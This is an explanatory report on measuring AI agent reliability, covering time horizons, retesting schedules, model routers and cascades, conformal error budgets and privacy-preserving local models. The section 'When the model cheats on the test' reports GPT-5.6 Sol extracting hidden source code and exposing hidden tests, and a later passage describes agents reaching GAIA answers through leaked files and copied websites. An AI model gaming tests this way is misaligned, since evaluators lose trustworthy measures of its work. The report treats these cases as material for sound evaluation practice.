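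The test of broken tools may have been milder than it looks. The software selected 20% of tool calls to fail, but according to the published outline of the code, it then retried each of them up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then have returned an error to the agent, which could explain why most agents scored so well.

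Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because two models with equal accuracy can still fail in different ways. They accept that a model capable enough never to err would also be reliable, making a separate measure redundant, but say current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

The objection is stronger for consistency than for robustness, because higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistent outcomes. In the long run, a model that is right 80% of the time can score as low as 0.36 for consistent outcomes, but one that is right 97% of the time scores at least 0.88, and one that is right 99% of the time scores at least 0.96. High accuracy on the test's own wording does not limit how badly the model does when patients phrase things differently.

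The tracker's results fall between the two positions. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest reliability scores, so accuracy is a reasonable guide when one candidate is much weaker than another. It is less useful for choosing among good candidates, since an agent with 66.5% accuracy and one with 79.1% both score 0.84 for reliability.

### How the required success rate changes the verdict

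METR summarises what a model can do as a time horizon, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR runs each model on a large set of software tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

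Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The most recent models in it date from the spring:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
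| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

For a two-hour task, all four models meet a 50% reliability requirement, but only Mythos Preview meets an 80% one. Opus 4.6 also ranks above Gemini at 50%, with nearly twice the horizon, but below it at 80%, although the intervals overlap so much that either ranking could be wrong.

Most organisations would want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the fitted curves held that far, which nobody has established, the 99% horizon would be about three minutes for Gemini and about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6. These figures are too uncertain to rely on, but they show how little one can infer from a 50% horizon about tasks that have to go right nearly every time.

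The estimates also depend on the tasks in the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, though neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, which is a good reason to quote intervals with the estimates.

### When the model cheats on the test

METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it revealed the hidden tests by adding code to its trial submissions.

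The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

- counted as failures: 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40)
- left out: 71 hours (13 to 11,400)
- counted as successes: more than 270 hours

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

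An organisation that wants to know how the model will perform at work has little reason to count cheating as success, since real tasks rarely come with a hidden answer to copy. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removes some of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could do honestly, but it is still the most useful choice, because a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may take them at work too. It may cheat more or less often at work than in the test, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

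Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours and found that at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate. An organisation that scores agents automatically should therefore have someone read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. The test also has few long tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 are for work of 16 hours or more.

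### From test cases to real ones

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on real patient messages than on scripted ones, which shows why a larger test isn't always better. If physicians had scripted 3,000 hazards instead of 27, the hospital would have had a very precise estimate of how well the model reads messages written by physicians, but it still wouldn't have known how well the model reads messages written by patients.

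METR similarly found that agents did substantially worse on software tasks when it scored their work as a whole than when it used automatic tests. It also warns that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project.

Both comparisons probably leave out part of the difference between testing and use. The real patient messages were still a fixed collection, with a known answer for each. In daily work, patients may change how they write once they know that software reads their messages first, and nurses may grow less careful with messages the model hasn't flagged. Only a trial in the live service can measure those effects.

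### What makes a result go out of date

Even a good test on real messages is evidence about only one model at one time. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and measurements from the exact system in use, including its model, prompt, and reference documents. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part of the system seems to have failed.

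Changes in the inputs are hard to detect from the model's output. Suppose the small model's sensitivity falls from 92% to 60% after a new clinic joins, as in the earlier example. It would then flag 555 messages a week instead of 587. But the weekly count would vary by up to about 46 in either direction by chance, so a drop of 32 would not stand out. Several weeks of low counts might reveal the fall in sensitivity, if nothing else had changed. Misses can also rise even if sensitivity stays the same. If the share of messages that are urgent doubled during a flu epidemic, the model would miss 16 urgent messages a week instead of 8, even at 92% sensitivity.

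An unannounced update to a cloud model is easier to detect. The hospital could store 300 old urgent messages and run them through the model every week, which would cost $15 a week at $0.05 a message. It should compare the answers message by message, because an update that fixes ten misses and introduces ten others leaves the total unchanged. It would also have to run the set several times at the start to learn how many answers vary when the model stays the same. This check can't reveal a change in the patients, however, because it reuses the same messages.

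Test answers can also leak. Princeton researchers audited the agent program used for GAIA and found three ways agents could get the answers. The folder an agent could open contained a file with the correct answer. File paths included the benchmark's name, so an agent could tell which test it was taking. Many agents also went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The researchers closed all three routes for the final version of the study.

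An organisation's private test is less exposed than a public one, but it can also become a worse predictor of reliability over time. Engineers who adjust a prompt after every failure gradually fit it to the test, and somebody may add the test messages to the fine-tuning data. The hospital should therefore keep some labelled messages that the people improving the system never see, and replace them from time to time.

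### When to retest

Some events call for a new test at once:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| A new model version or prompt, or changed answers on the fixed set | The fixed set, then a shadow run on fresh messages |
| A new clinic or another group of patients | A random sample of messages from that group |
| New reference documents or tools | The tasks that use them |
| A leak of test messages into prompts or training data | A test with new messages |
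| A serious miss | More cases of the same kind |

Gradual changes don't announce themselves, so the hospital also needs a schedule. Testing more often costs more, while testing less often lets a fault last longer. If faults are equally likely to begin at any time and the next test always reveals them, the cheapest interval is

interval in weeks = √(2 × cost of a test ÷ (faults per week × weekly cost of an unnoticed fault))

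In a full test of the small model, nurses read a week's unflagged messages, which costs about $18,800. Suppose that once a year something lowers the model's sensitivity to 60%, adding 32 misses a week. If a miss costs $333, the fault costs $10,656 a week and the best interval between tests is 13 to 14 weeks. At $1,000 a miss, it is about eight weeks. The hospital can only guess how often such faults occur until the model has been in use for some years, but the interval depends on the square root of the fault rate, so a wrong guess has a smaller effect. If faults were four times as common, the hospital would have to test only twice as often. Cheaper ways of finding misses, such as auditing a sample, would also shorten the interval. At $10,000 a miss, the best interval is two and a half weeks, but if misses are that costly, the nurses should be reading every message.

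## Whether a system can tell which cases need a stronger model

A retest shows the hospital how many urgent messages its small model misses in a week, but not which of next week's messages the model will get wrong. If software could recognise those messages, the hospital could send only them to the cloud model and leave the rest to the small one.

### Routers and cascades

Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, survey two ways of dividing the work. A router chooses before any model has answered:

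1. Software converts the request into features, such as its length or an embedding (a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings).
2. A predictor trained on past requests estimates how likely each model is to answer correctly, and often what the answer will cost.
3. The router picks the model with the best balance of the two, and that model's answer is final.

A cascade decides after a first attempt:

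1. The small model answers every case.
2. A scoring method estimates whether the answer is right. It may ask the model to check its own work, or run the model several times and see whether the answers agree.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the cascade defers the case to a stronger model, which answers it afresh.

With a router, the organisation pays for one model per request, plus a little for the routing. With a cascade, it pays for both models and waits for both on every deferred case, but the decision to defer can draw on the first model's attempt at the task.

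If the cascade for the hospital's inbox sent the cloud model only the 587 messages that the small model flags, the cloud model could remove false alarms. It couldn't recover any of the eight misses, because they are all among the 9,413 messages that the small model doesn't flag. To recover those, the cascade has to find the "not urgent" answers that are wrong.

### The error rate of a cascade

Zellinger and Thomson give a formula for how often a cascade of two models is wrong:

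error rate = (1 − *d*) × *e*(small) + *d* × *e*(large) + Cov(*D*, large model wrong) − Cov(*D*, small model wrong)

Here *D* is the event that the cascade defers a case, *d* is the share of cases it defers, and *e* is each model's error rate over all cases. The covariance, Cov, measures how much more often two events happen together than they would by chance.

Suppose the small model gets 10% of cases wrong, the large model gets 2% wrong, and the cascade defers 20% of cases to the large model. If it picks those cases at random, both covariances are zero and the error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. Deferring a fifth of the cases therefore closes a fifth of the gap between the two models' error rates.

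Suppose the deferred cases include four fifths of the small model's errors. Deferral and error then coincide in 8% of all cases, compared with the 2% expected by chance, so the last covariance is 6% and the error rate falls to 2.4%. This assumes that the large model does no worse on deferred cases than on others. If all its errors fall among the deferred cases, because the same cases are hard for both models, the error rate is 4%.

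At the hospital's running costs of $0.001 and $0.05 a case, the cascade costs $0.011 a case, or $0.039 less than the large model alone. The price of error determines whether that saving is worth the extra mistakes:

| How the cascade picks the 20% it defers | Error rate | Large model alone is better if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.4% | $0.61 |
| It catches four fifths of the small model's errors, but many are hard for both models | 4.0% | $1.95 |
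| It catches four fifths, and the large model does as well on them as on other cases | 2.4% | $9.75 |

If the cascade passed to the large model every case that the small model got wrong, it would make no more errors than the large model alone, and possibly fewer. Whether mixing models is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how well the system recognises the small model's mistakes.

The system has to pick out doubtful cases more accurately for the inbox, because the mistakes are so rare. Suppose the hospital sends the 1,000 most doubtful of the unflagged messages to the cloud model. Running the model on them costs $50 and, at its usual rate, produces about 30 more false alarms, which cost $60 in nurses' time. If the 1,000 messages were no better than a random selection, they would contain, on average, fewer than one of the eight misses. If they contained six and the cloud model recognised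 all six, the hospital would be left with two misses a week and would spend $1,110 on running costs and false alarms, compared with three misses and $1,094 if it used the cloud model alone.

But the cloud model's three misses could be among those six messages. The hospital would then have five misses, and using the cloud model for everything would be cheaper and safer. The hospital would have to run both models on the same urgent messages to find out how much their misses overlap.

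### When one strong model beats a cascade

Zellinger and Thomson built three cascades for hard mathematics questions. In each cascade, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 405B answered first and then estimated the chance that its answer was right. Deferred questions went to the reasoning model Qwen3 235B in all three. They used 250 questions to set the threshold for deferral and another 250 to test the result.

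If waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone was generally better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. Putting a price on waiting favored cascades, because their first model answers much faster than Qwen3. The break-even cost of an error rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute.

The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the situations Zellinger and Thomson examined, even when an error cost as much as $10,000. Yet on its own, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3. Zellinger and Thomson attribute the cascade's result to better self-checking, since the model's deferrals had the highest covariance with its errors. An organisation choosing the first model for a cascade should therefore measure how closely each candidate's deferrals match its errors, as well as how many errors it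 makes.

The exception is based on one model and 250 questions. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the study, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate than they were. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small, because the model was given the correct answer when grading but not when checking itself.

### Routers compared with one another

A router has to predict mistakes without seeing an attempt, which is harder. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. On average, only 0.22 percentage points separated first place from fifth. One of the simplest methods, which picks the model that did best on the most similar past requests, was always at or near the top.

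The researchers compared the routers with an oracle, which is given the results in advance and picks a correct model whenever there is one. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than the oracle. No real system could match the oracle, and models are sometimes right by luck, but luck explains little of the gap. When Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times on their own collection and used the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained.

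Most of the shortfall came from questions that few of the models could answer. On these questions, the routers chose each model about as often as they did across all questions, and strongly favoured the model that was best overall. They seem to have learned how good each model is in general without learning which one can answer a particular question. Increasing the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using larger encoders and fine-tuning them raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need evidence from a partial or first attempt, which would make them more like cascades.

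The study's main comparison omits random routing and the best single model. A router that nearly always picks that single model would score respectably, so the study can't establish that an organisation gains anything by installing a router.

### Routers compared with random choice

Random routing is a fair baseline for judging a router. If a random 30% of requests go to the stronger of two models, average cost and accuracy will both be 30% of the way from the weaker model's to the stronger's. A router is useful only if it is more accurate than random routing at the same average cost.

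Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, ran this test on six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 questions in eight categories, including coding, office work and tool use. The random baseline chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 models in the study. No router beat it:

| Router | Settings tested | Accuracy compared with random choice at the same cost, in points |
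|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 and −1.8 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | −2.2 and −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 and −8.8 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 |

Only the vLLM router's result is close enough to zero to be due to chance, and the researchers had fitted that router to their own training questions. Some of the other routers couldn't use Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was new. But none of them beat a random choice between models they did have, so the age of their models doesn't explain their results.

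The best single model is also hard to beat here. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a router could gain little by choosing between them. Wang and colleagues, who work at the AI company Fastino Labs, built their own router, but it only matched random choice. They conclude that the choice of models matters more than the router.

That conflicts with Moslem and Kelleher, who write that a well-designed router can outperform the strongest individual model by using each model for what it does best. Wang and colleagues looked for such specialities and found only weak ones among their 26 models, though they accept that specialities can matter more in older and more varied collections of models. They used only English benchmark questions that needed a single answer, and each model attempted each question once. Routers might therefore do better or worse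 on an organisation's own traffic.

### Why the hardest cases may not be the ones to defer

Wang and colleagues also found that none of the routers had more than a weak tendency to send harder questions to stronger models. Part of the reason is that the usual way of scoring routers gives them little incentive to. In a standard model of test results, the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − *d*), where θ is the model's ability, *d* is now the question's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gain from using the stronger model is then

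gain = σ(θ(strong) − *d*) − σ(θ(weak) − *d*)

Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one an ability of 0. On a question of difficulty 1, the strong model succeeds 73% of the time and the weak one 27%, a gain of 46 points. The gain is only about 4 points at difficulty 5, where both nearly always fail, and at difficulty −3, where both nearly always succeed. A router designed to get the most correct answers per dollar will therefore use the strong model for moderately hard questions.

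Wang and colleagues would rather reward routers for sending the hardest questions to the strong model anyway, because they think users would want that. They present this as a judgement that readers may reject. In the hospital, a message so vague that both models would misread it needs a nurse, but a system that can only choose between the two models can't send it to a nurse.

### How bad labels produce bad routers

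Engineers training a router need a record of which model each past request required. Garg and Sagtani (2026) show how such a record can be misleading in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. They ran four Gemma 4 models, from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, on 51,689 questions. A separate copy of one of these models graded the answers, and they labelled each question with the smallest model that got full marks.

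The researchers trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions and tested them on 3,000 more. The routers picked the labelled model in 79.3% to 79.4% of cases, but they almost always chose the smallest model, and choosing it every time would have scored 79.3%. When the researchers replaced the features of each request with random numbers, the score didn't change. Similarly, the hospital's imaginary model that flags nothing scores 99% by always giving the most common answer.

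Giving the rarer labels more weight in training cut accuracy to 41.6%, but the router then recognised 55% of the requests that needed the largest model. It could well be the better router for an organisation where errors have serious consequences. Garg and Sagtani compared the three routers with always using the smallest model, not with a random mix of models at equal cost. They therefore show that these routers learned almost nothing, but not how a good router would compare with a random mix.

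The marks were unreliable too. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the marking model gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers. A direct comparison with the answer key, which left out answers with no readable choice, found that 82.1% were correct. On medical exam questions, the marking model gave full marks to too many answers, 88.8% compared with 83.3% using the answer key, apparently because it rewarded confident medical prose. Length limits had also cut off more than half the answers in both collections. A hospital that used a model to label its training messages could build these errors into its router.

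One of Garg and Sagtani's examples is a question about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

### New kinds of request

That router was trained on general instructions rather than medical questions. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on requests that differ from their training data in this way. They removed one family of tasks at a time, trained routers on the rest, and compared their scores on the removed family with those of the best single model. The score was accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

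A router that looked up the 100 most similar past requests scored 0.6615 on one benchmark and 0.7529 on the other. Always using the best single model scored 0.6618 and 0.7575. The router matched new requests to old ones with similar topics or formats, but this similarity was a poor guide to which model a request needed.

Torti and colleagues then replaced the ordinary embedding with the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter language model that had processed the request but not generated an answer. The same lookup method now scored 0.7007 and 0.7731, ahead of the best single model on both benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a router can be worth using, but the gains are modest. Both benchmarks also use older models with more varied abilities, which gives a router more opportunity to improve on any single model.

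### Choosing the cheapest router that passes

A router that does well in a test may still perform worse once deployed. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator with a fixed contract. The contract limits errors among the requests the router answers. It also sets a minimum share of requests the router must answer, because a router can look more accurate by declining difficult ones. The operator tests a menu of routers on an audit sample and deploys the cheapest one that meets both terms.

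Across 19 families of tasks, the cheapest router that passed the audit broke the contract on fresh data in 32.22% of deployments. For routers trained on the text of past requests, the rate was 34% (334 of 983). Cheap routers tend to be close to the limits, so choosing the cheapest one that passes favours those that were lucky in the audit, much as picking the best of 20 models on one test favours lucky models.

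Failures fell sharply, to 1.78% of deployments, when Hu and colleagues added a safety margin by requiring routers to beat both limits by 10 percentage points in the audit. A method that also allowed for each router's statistical uncertainty reduced failures to 0.73%, but the routers it chose cost more than twice as much to run on average. The researchers compared selection rules only with one another, not with random routing or the best single model. They tested the rules by replaying stored benchmark results. Their strictest contract still allowed a 30% error rate, so the study provides little evidence about very demanding standards.

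### Setting the threshold from an error budget

Conformal methods start from the other end. The organisation decides how many errors it will accept, and a calibration procedure turns that budget into a threshold for deferral. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, do this for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers:

1. Collect *n* cases with known answers that resemble the cases to come.
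2. Run the small model 16 times on each case. The score is the share of runs that did not give the right answer, so 10 right answers in 16 runs make a score of 0.375.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For an error budget α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and a budget of 5%, that is the 95th.
4. Run the model 16 times on a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and keep the answers that score no higher than the threshold.
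5. If exactly one answer is left, return it. If there are several or none, defer the case to the next model, which has a threshold of its own.

Suppose the 16 runs give answer A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and about 0.94 for C and D. With a threshold of 0.5, the cascade keeps only A and returns it. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps both A and B, so it defers to the stronger model. A smaller error budget means a higher threshold, so the cascade keeps more answers and defers more often.

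The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right answer therefore scores above the 95th calibration case at most 5% of the time, however inaccurate the model's confidence estimates are.

The error limits of the models in a cascade add up. With two models at 5% each, the cascade is guaranteed to accept a wrong answer in at most 10% of cases, so an organisation that wants 5% overall should set each model's limit at 2.5%. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the last model still leaves more than one answer. Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks with four families of models. Their cascades beat the best cascade with an ordinary tuned threshold in most combinations, especially where the questions required reasoning.

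Running the hospital's small model 16 times would raise its cost to $0.016 a message. If the cloud model then ran once on each deferred message, the two models together would cost less than the cloud model alone only if the small model settled more than 32% of the messages.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide the error budget among the models in a cascade, then use separate data to check that each model stays within its share. If one doesn't, the operator knows which model failed and uses a fallback chosen in advance. On three benchmarks, this method accepted 1.3 to 2 percentage points fewer wrong answers than a single check on the whole cascade. But the comparison used a budget of 45%, far more error than most organisations would accept.

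Sun and colleagues also explain that such a budget is a share of all cases. If a model accepts 10 of 100 cases and gets two of them wrong, it uses two percentage points of the budget, although 20% of its accepted answers are wrong.

### What the guarantee is worth in a monitoring task

In the hospital, a budget for errors over all messages would be almost meaningless, because a model that flags nothing would meet a budget of 1%. The hospital would have to calibrate on urgent messages alone and set a budget for how many of them the model misses.

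With 99 urgent messages and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. The system could then leave a message unread only if it looked less urgent than every urgent message in the sample. If the small model called even one of those 99 messages "not urgent" in all 16 runs, the threshold would be 1 and "urgent" would stay on the list for every message. The hospital would then have to defer every message that the model didn't flag, so the guarantee would hold but the savings would be lost. This is quite likely, since the model misses eight urgent messages in 100. A conformal method can't make a model better at recognising its mistakes, so if the model is confidently wrong, a strict budget means deferring nearly everything.

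Stricter limits on misses also require more data. A limit of one miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 urgent messages for calibration, and nurses would have to read the whole inbox for ten weeks to collect them.

The guarantee, like a pass mark, is an average over all urgent messages, so a system can meet it and still fail on every message about one rare kind of emergency.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the hospital takes on a clinic whose patients write differently, the guarantee no longer applies to their messages, and the cascade's output may not reveal this. The small model may misread their slang as consistently over 16 runs as it reads familiar messages correctly. Nurses would have to read all of the new clinic's messages until the hospital had enough urgent ones to calibrate again.

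## How much accuracy is lost by keeping data on the device

A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient messages to outside servers can't pass the doubtful ones to a cloud model. It has to accept the accuracy it can get on its own machines, or find a way to use a cloud model without revealing what patients wrote. How much accuracy it loses depends on whether the model runs on a phone or a server, and on whether the task takes one step or many.

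### Phone-sized models and cloud models on the same tasks

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as agents on the same tasks. Two of the three test sets came from τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The third was a sample of 20 questions from GAIA, the test of web browsing and file reading.

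In *OpenPhone*, Jiang and Huang (2025) tested agents that operate Android apps by reading and tapping the screen. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for this work and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 138 tasks in the AndroidLab benchmark.

| Task | Phone-sized model | Cloud model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (50 tasks) | 49.3% | 88.7% | 39.4 |
| Retail customer service (115 tasks) | 37.7% | 59.6% | 21.9 |
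| GAIA (20 tasks) | 5.0% | 48.3% | 43.3 |
| Operating phone apps (138 tasks) | 15.2% | 56.5% | 41.3 |

The measured retail gap is probably too small. When Yuan and colleagues divided the work better between the same two models, without hiding anything from the cloud, the pair completed 89.8% of the retail tasks. The ordinary agent program had apparently held Gemini back, which partly explains why the measured gap was so small.

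Both studies tested phone-sized models on hardware much faster than a phone. Qwen3-4B ran on a data-centre chip, and Jiang and Huang measured response times on desktop graphics cards. On one of these cards, a 7-billion-parameter model took about 50% longer to respond than their 3-billion-parameter model. Jiang and Huang expect a larger difference on phones.

These gaps are so wide partly because agents have to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a local model gets each step right 95% of the time and a cloud model 99%, and neither can recover from a mistake. Over 20 steps, the local model finishes 36% of tasks and the cloud model 82%, so a four-point gap per step becomes a 46-point gap per task.

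The accuracy gap can disappear when the task is a single narrow call, as Intercom and NVIDIA found when they fine-tuned smaller models to replace larger ones. But fine-tuning the phone agent's 3-billion-parameter model only raised its success rate from 2.2% to 15.2%, which is still too low to be useful. Deciding whether a patient's message is urgent is a single call, so the invented hospital's gap of five points is more realistic than a gap of 40.

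### Larger models on an organisation's own servers

An organisation that keeps its data on-premises doesn't have to use a phone-sized model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, trained a family of phone agents at Alibaba in four sizes, which makes the effect of size easier to see. On AndroidWorld, another test of tasks in Android apps, the results were:

| Parameters | Success rate |
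|---|---|
| 2 billion | 49.1% |
| 8 billion | 70.7% |
| 32 billion | 73.3% |
| 235 billion | 76.7% |

Going from 2 to 8 billion parameters closes more than three quarters of the accuracy gap between the smallest model and the largest. Jiang and Huang consider models of 7 billion parameters and above too large for phones, but a laptop or a modest server can run one of 8 billion. So an organisation that moves the work from its employees' phones to a server in the building may recover most of the lost accuracy without sending any data out of the building.

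Larger local models also tended to do better in Jiang and Huang's results, though less consistently. GLM-4.5V, an open model, completed 49.3% of the AndroidLab tasks, compared with 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is about ten of the 138 tasks and could be due to chance. Two agents with 72 billion parameters scored 44.2% and 41.3%, while a general model with 32 billion scored 31.2%. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained for phone use scored 46.4%, more than either 72-billion-parameter agent. Some of these agents received a text description of the screen as well as the image, so the comparison mixes the effects of size, training and input.

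Accuracy on airline booking and phone app tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on clinical or legal text. A hospital or law firm could use these figures to decide which model sizes to try, but it would have to measure the accuracy gap on its own documents.

### Keeping the document local

An organisation that still needs a cloud model can try to limit what the cloud receives. One approach is to keep the long document local and ask the cloud model only how to do the task. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of this kind. In Minions (Narayan and colleagues, 2025), the cloud model breaks a task into simpler subtasks, and a local model carries them out on the document. In one version of CoGenesis, the cloud model turns a general instruction into an outline, and the local model fills in the personal details.

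Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a 300-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. The cloud model might suggest searching each page for mentions of price changes and then checking which clauses limit those changes. The local model would do the searching. This suits small models because each subtask is short and simple, although the local model can still miss the relevant clause.

Wang and colleagues class Minions as a method for dividing work efficiently rather than protecting privacy. The cloud provider still learns that somebody is examining a supply contract for price rises. If the local model also sends its findings back for the cloud model to combine, they may contain the passages the lawyer wanted to protect.

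### Rewriting the request

PAPILLON, another system from 2025, uses a local model to rewrite the user's whole request without the private details before sending it to the cloud. This is flexible because the local model can follow any instruction about what counts as private. But the local model isn't guaranteed to remove every private detail, and a small model may also remove something the cloud model needs.

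Both problems appeared when Yuan and colleagues tested PAPILLON with Qwen3-4B as the rewriter. More than 85% of the private items still reached the cloud in all three sets of agent tasks. In the airline test under the strictest privacy rules, 94.4% of private items leaked, and the system completed 54.7% of the tasks, about five percentage points more than the 49.3% Qwen3-4B completed alone.

PAPILLON was a rival to Yuan and colleagues' own system, and they had to extend it to work with tools. A stronger local model might also rewrite requests much better. But their result shows that an organisation can't assume a request is safe just because a model has rewritten it.

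### Replacing private values with placeholders

Yuan and colleagues' own system, PAAC, gives the local model less freedom. In their example, a user asks how much of a $1,234 bank balance will be left after paying $1,000 in rent. The cloud model needs to know that it should subtract the rent from the balance, but it doesn't need either number. PAAC works as follows:

1. The user lists the kinds of information that are private. The local model finds them in the request and proposes a labelled placeholder for each, such as BALANCE or RENT.
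2. An ordinary program checks that putting the values back would restore the original text. It records each pair and makes the substitutions. A recorded value stays masked in every later message, even if the local model fails to recognise it again.
3. The cloud model plans the next step using the placeholders.
4. The program puts the real values back and runs the step, for example by calling a calculator.
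5. The local model summarises the result, and the program masks the summary before sending it to the cloud.
6. When both models judge that the task is complete, the local model writes the answer with the real values.

Placeholders work better here than invented values would. If the program changed the balance to $1,500 and the rent to $980, the cloud model could answer $520, and getting the right answer of $234 would require redoing the calculation. A cloud model that sees only BALANCE and RENT has to specify the subtraction, which the device can then perform on the real numbers.

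The table shows results for the standard version of PAAC. The middle level of protection hides names, email addresses, dates and internal records, and the strictest level also hides items such as products and search results.

| | Local model alone | Cloud model alone, nothing hidden | PAAC, nothing hidden | PAAC, middle level | PAAC, strictest level | Private items leaked at strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
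| Airline | 49.3% | 88.7% | 84.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% | 15.7% |
| Retail | 37.7% | 59.6% | 89.8% | 69.3% | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| GAIA | 5.0% | 48.3% | 58.3% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 20.0% |

PAAC beat the local model alone in every case, so masked help from the cloud was better than none. But in both customer-service tests, moving from no protection to the middle level lowered accuracy by about 20 points. These results don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that PAAC's accuracy remains stable as privacy rules tighten. The GAIA figures vary too much to settle the question, since one task out of 20 is worth five points.

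PAAC leaked far less than the usual alternative, software that looks for names and numbers by pattern. When that software filtered requests to Gemini, about half of the private items reached the cloud in both customer-service tests at the strictest level. But even at a 16% leak rate, a request containing five private items has a 58% chance of leaking at least one.

The leakage figures also count only exact copies of items that a panel of three models identified as private. They don't measure what the labels reveal, such as the fact that a user has rent to pay, or whether someone could identify the user from the rest of the text.

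Masking also prevents the cloud model from using information it has about the hidden item. Yuan and colleagues give the example of travel planning, where a model that isn't given a city's name can't use information about that city. Similarly, a model that received only the placeholder MEDICATION couldn't warn about the drug's side effects.

### Hiding the purpose of the request

A request can reveal sensitive information even if it contains no private values. Wang and colleagues imagine a public-health authority that asks how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even if the authority removes every name and number, the cloud provider can infer that supplies are short, and perhaps that an epidemic has begun.

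The PriCon system disguises the task as a different one with the same mathematical structure. The medical supplies become computer chips, and the hospitals become computing jobs that need them. If the authority also wants to hide that it is allocating something, PriCon can turn the problem into a search for the cheapest route through a network. The local model keeps a key for translating the cloud model's solution back into hospitals and supplies.

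Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks and asked the cloud model to guess the real setting and the real calculation. Its first guess was right about both in 93% to 96% of cases when the local model had only removed private values, but in none with PriCon's full disguise. Hiding the real request among 20 decoys reduced correct guesses to 3% or 4%, but required 36 to 40 rounds of messages. PriCon needed about seven rounds and used roughly seven times as much text as removing the values.

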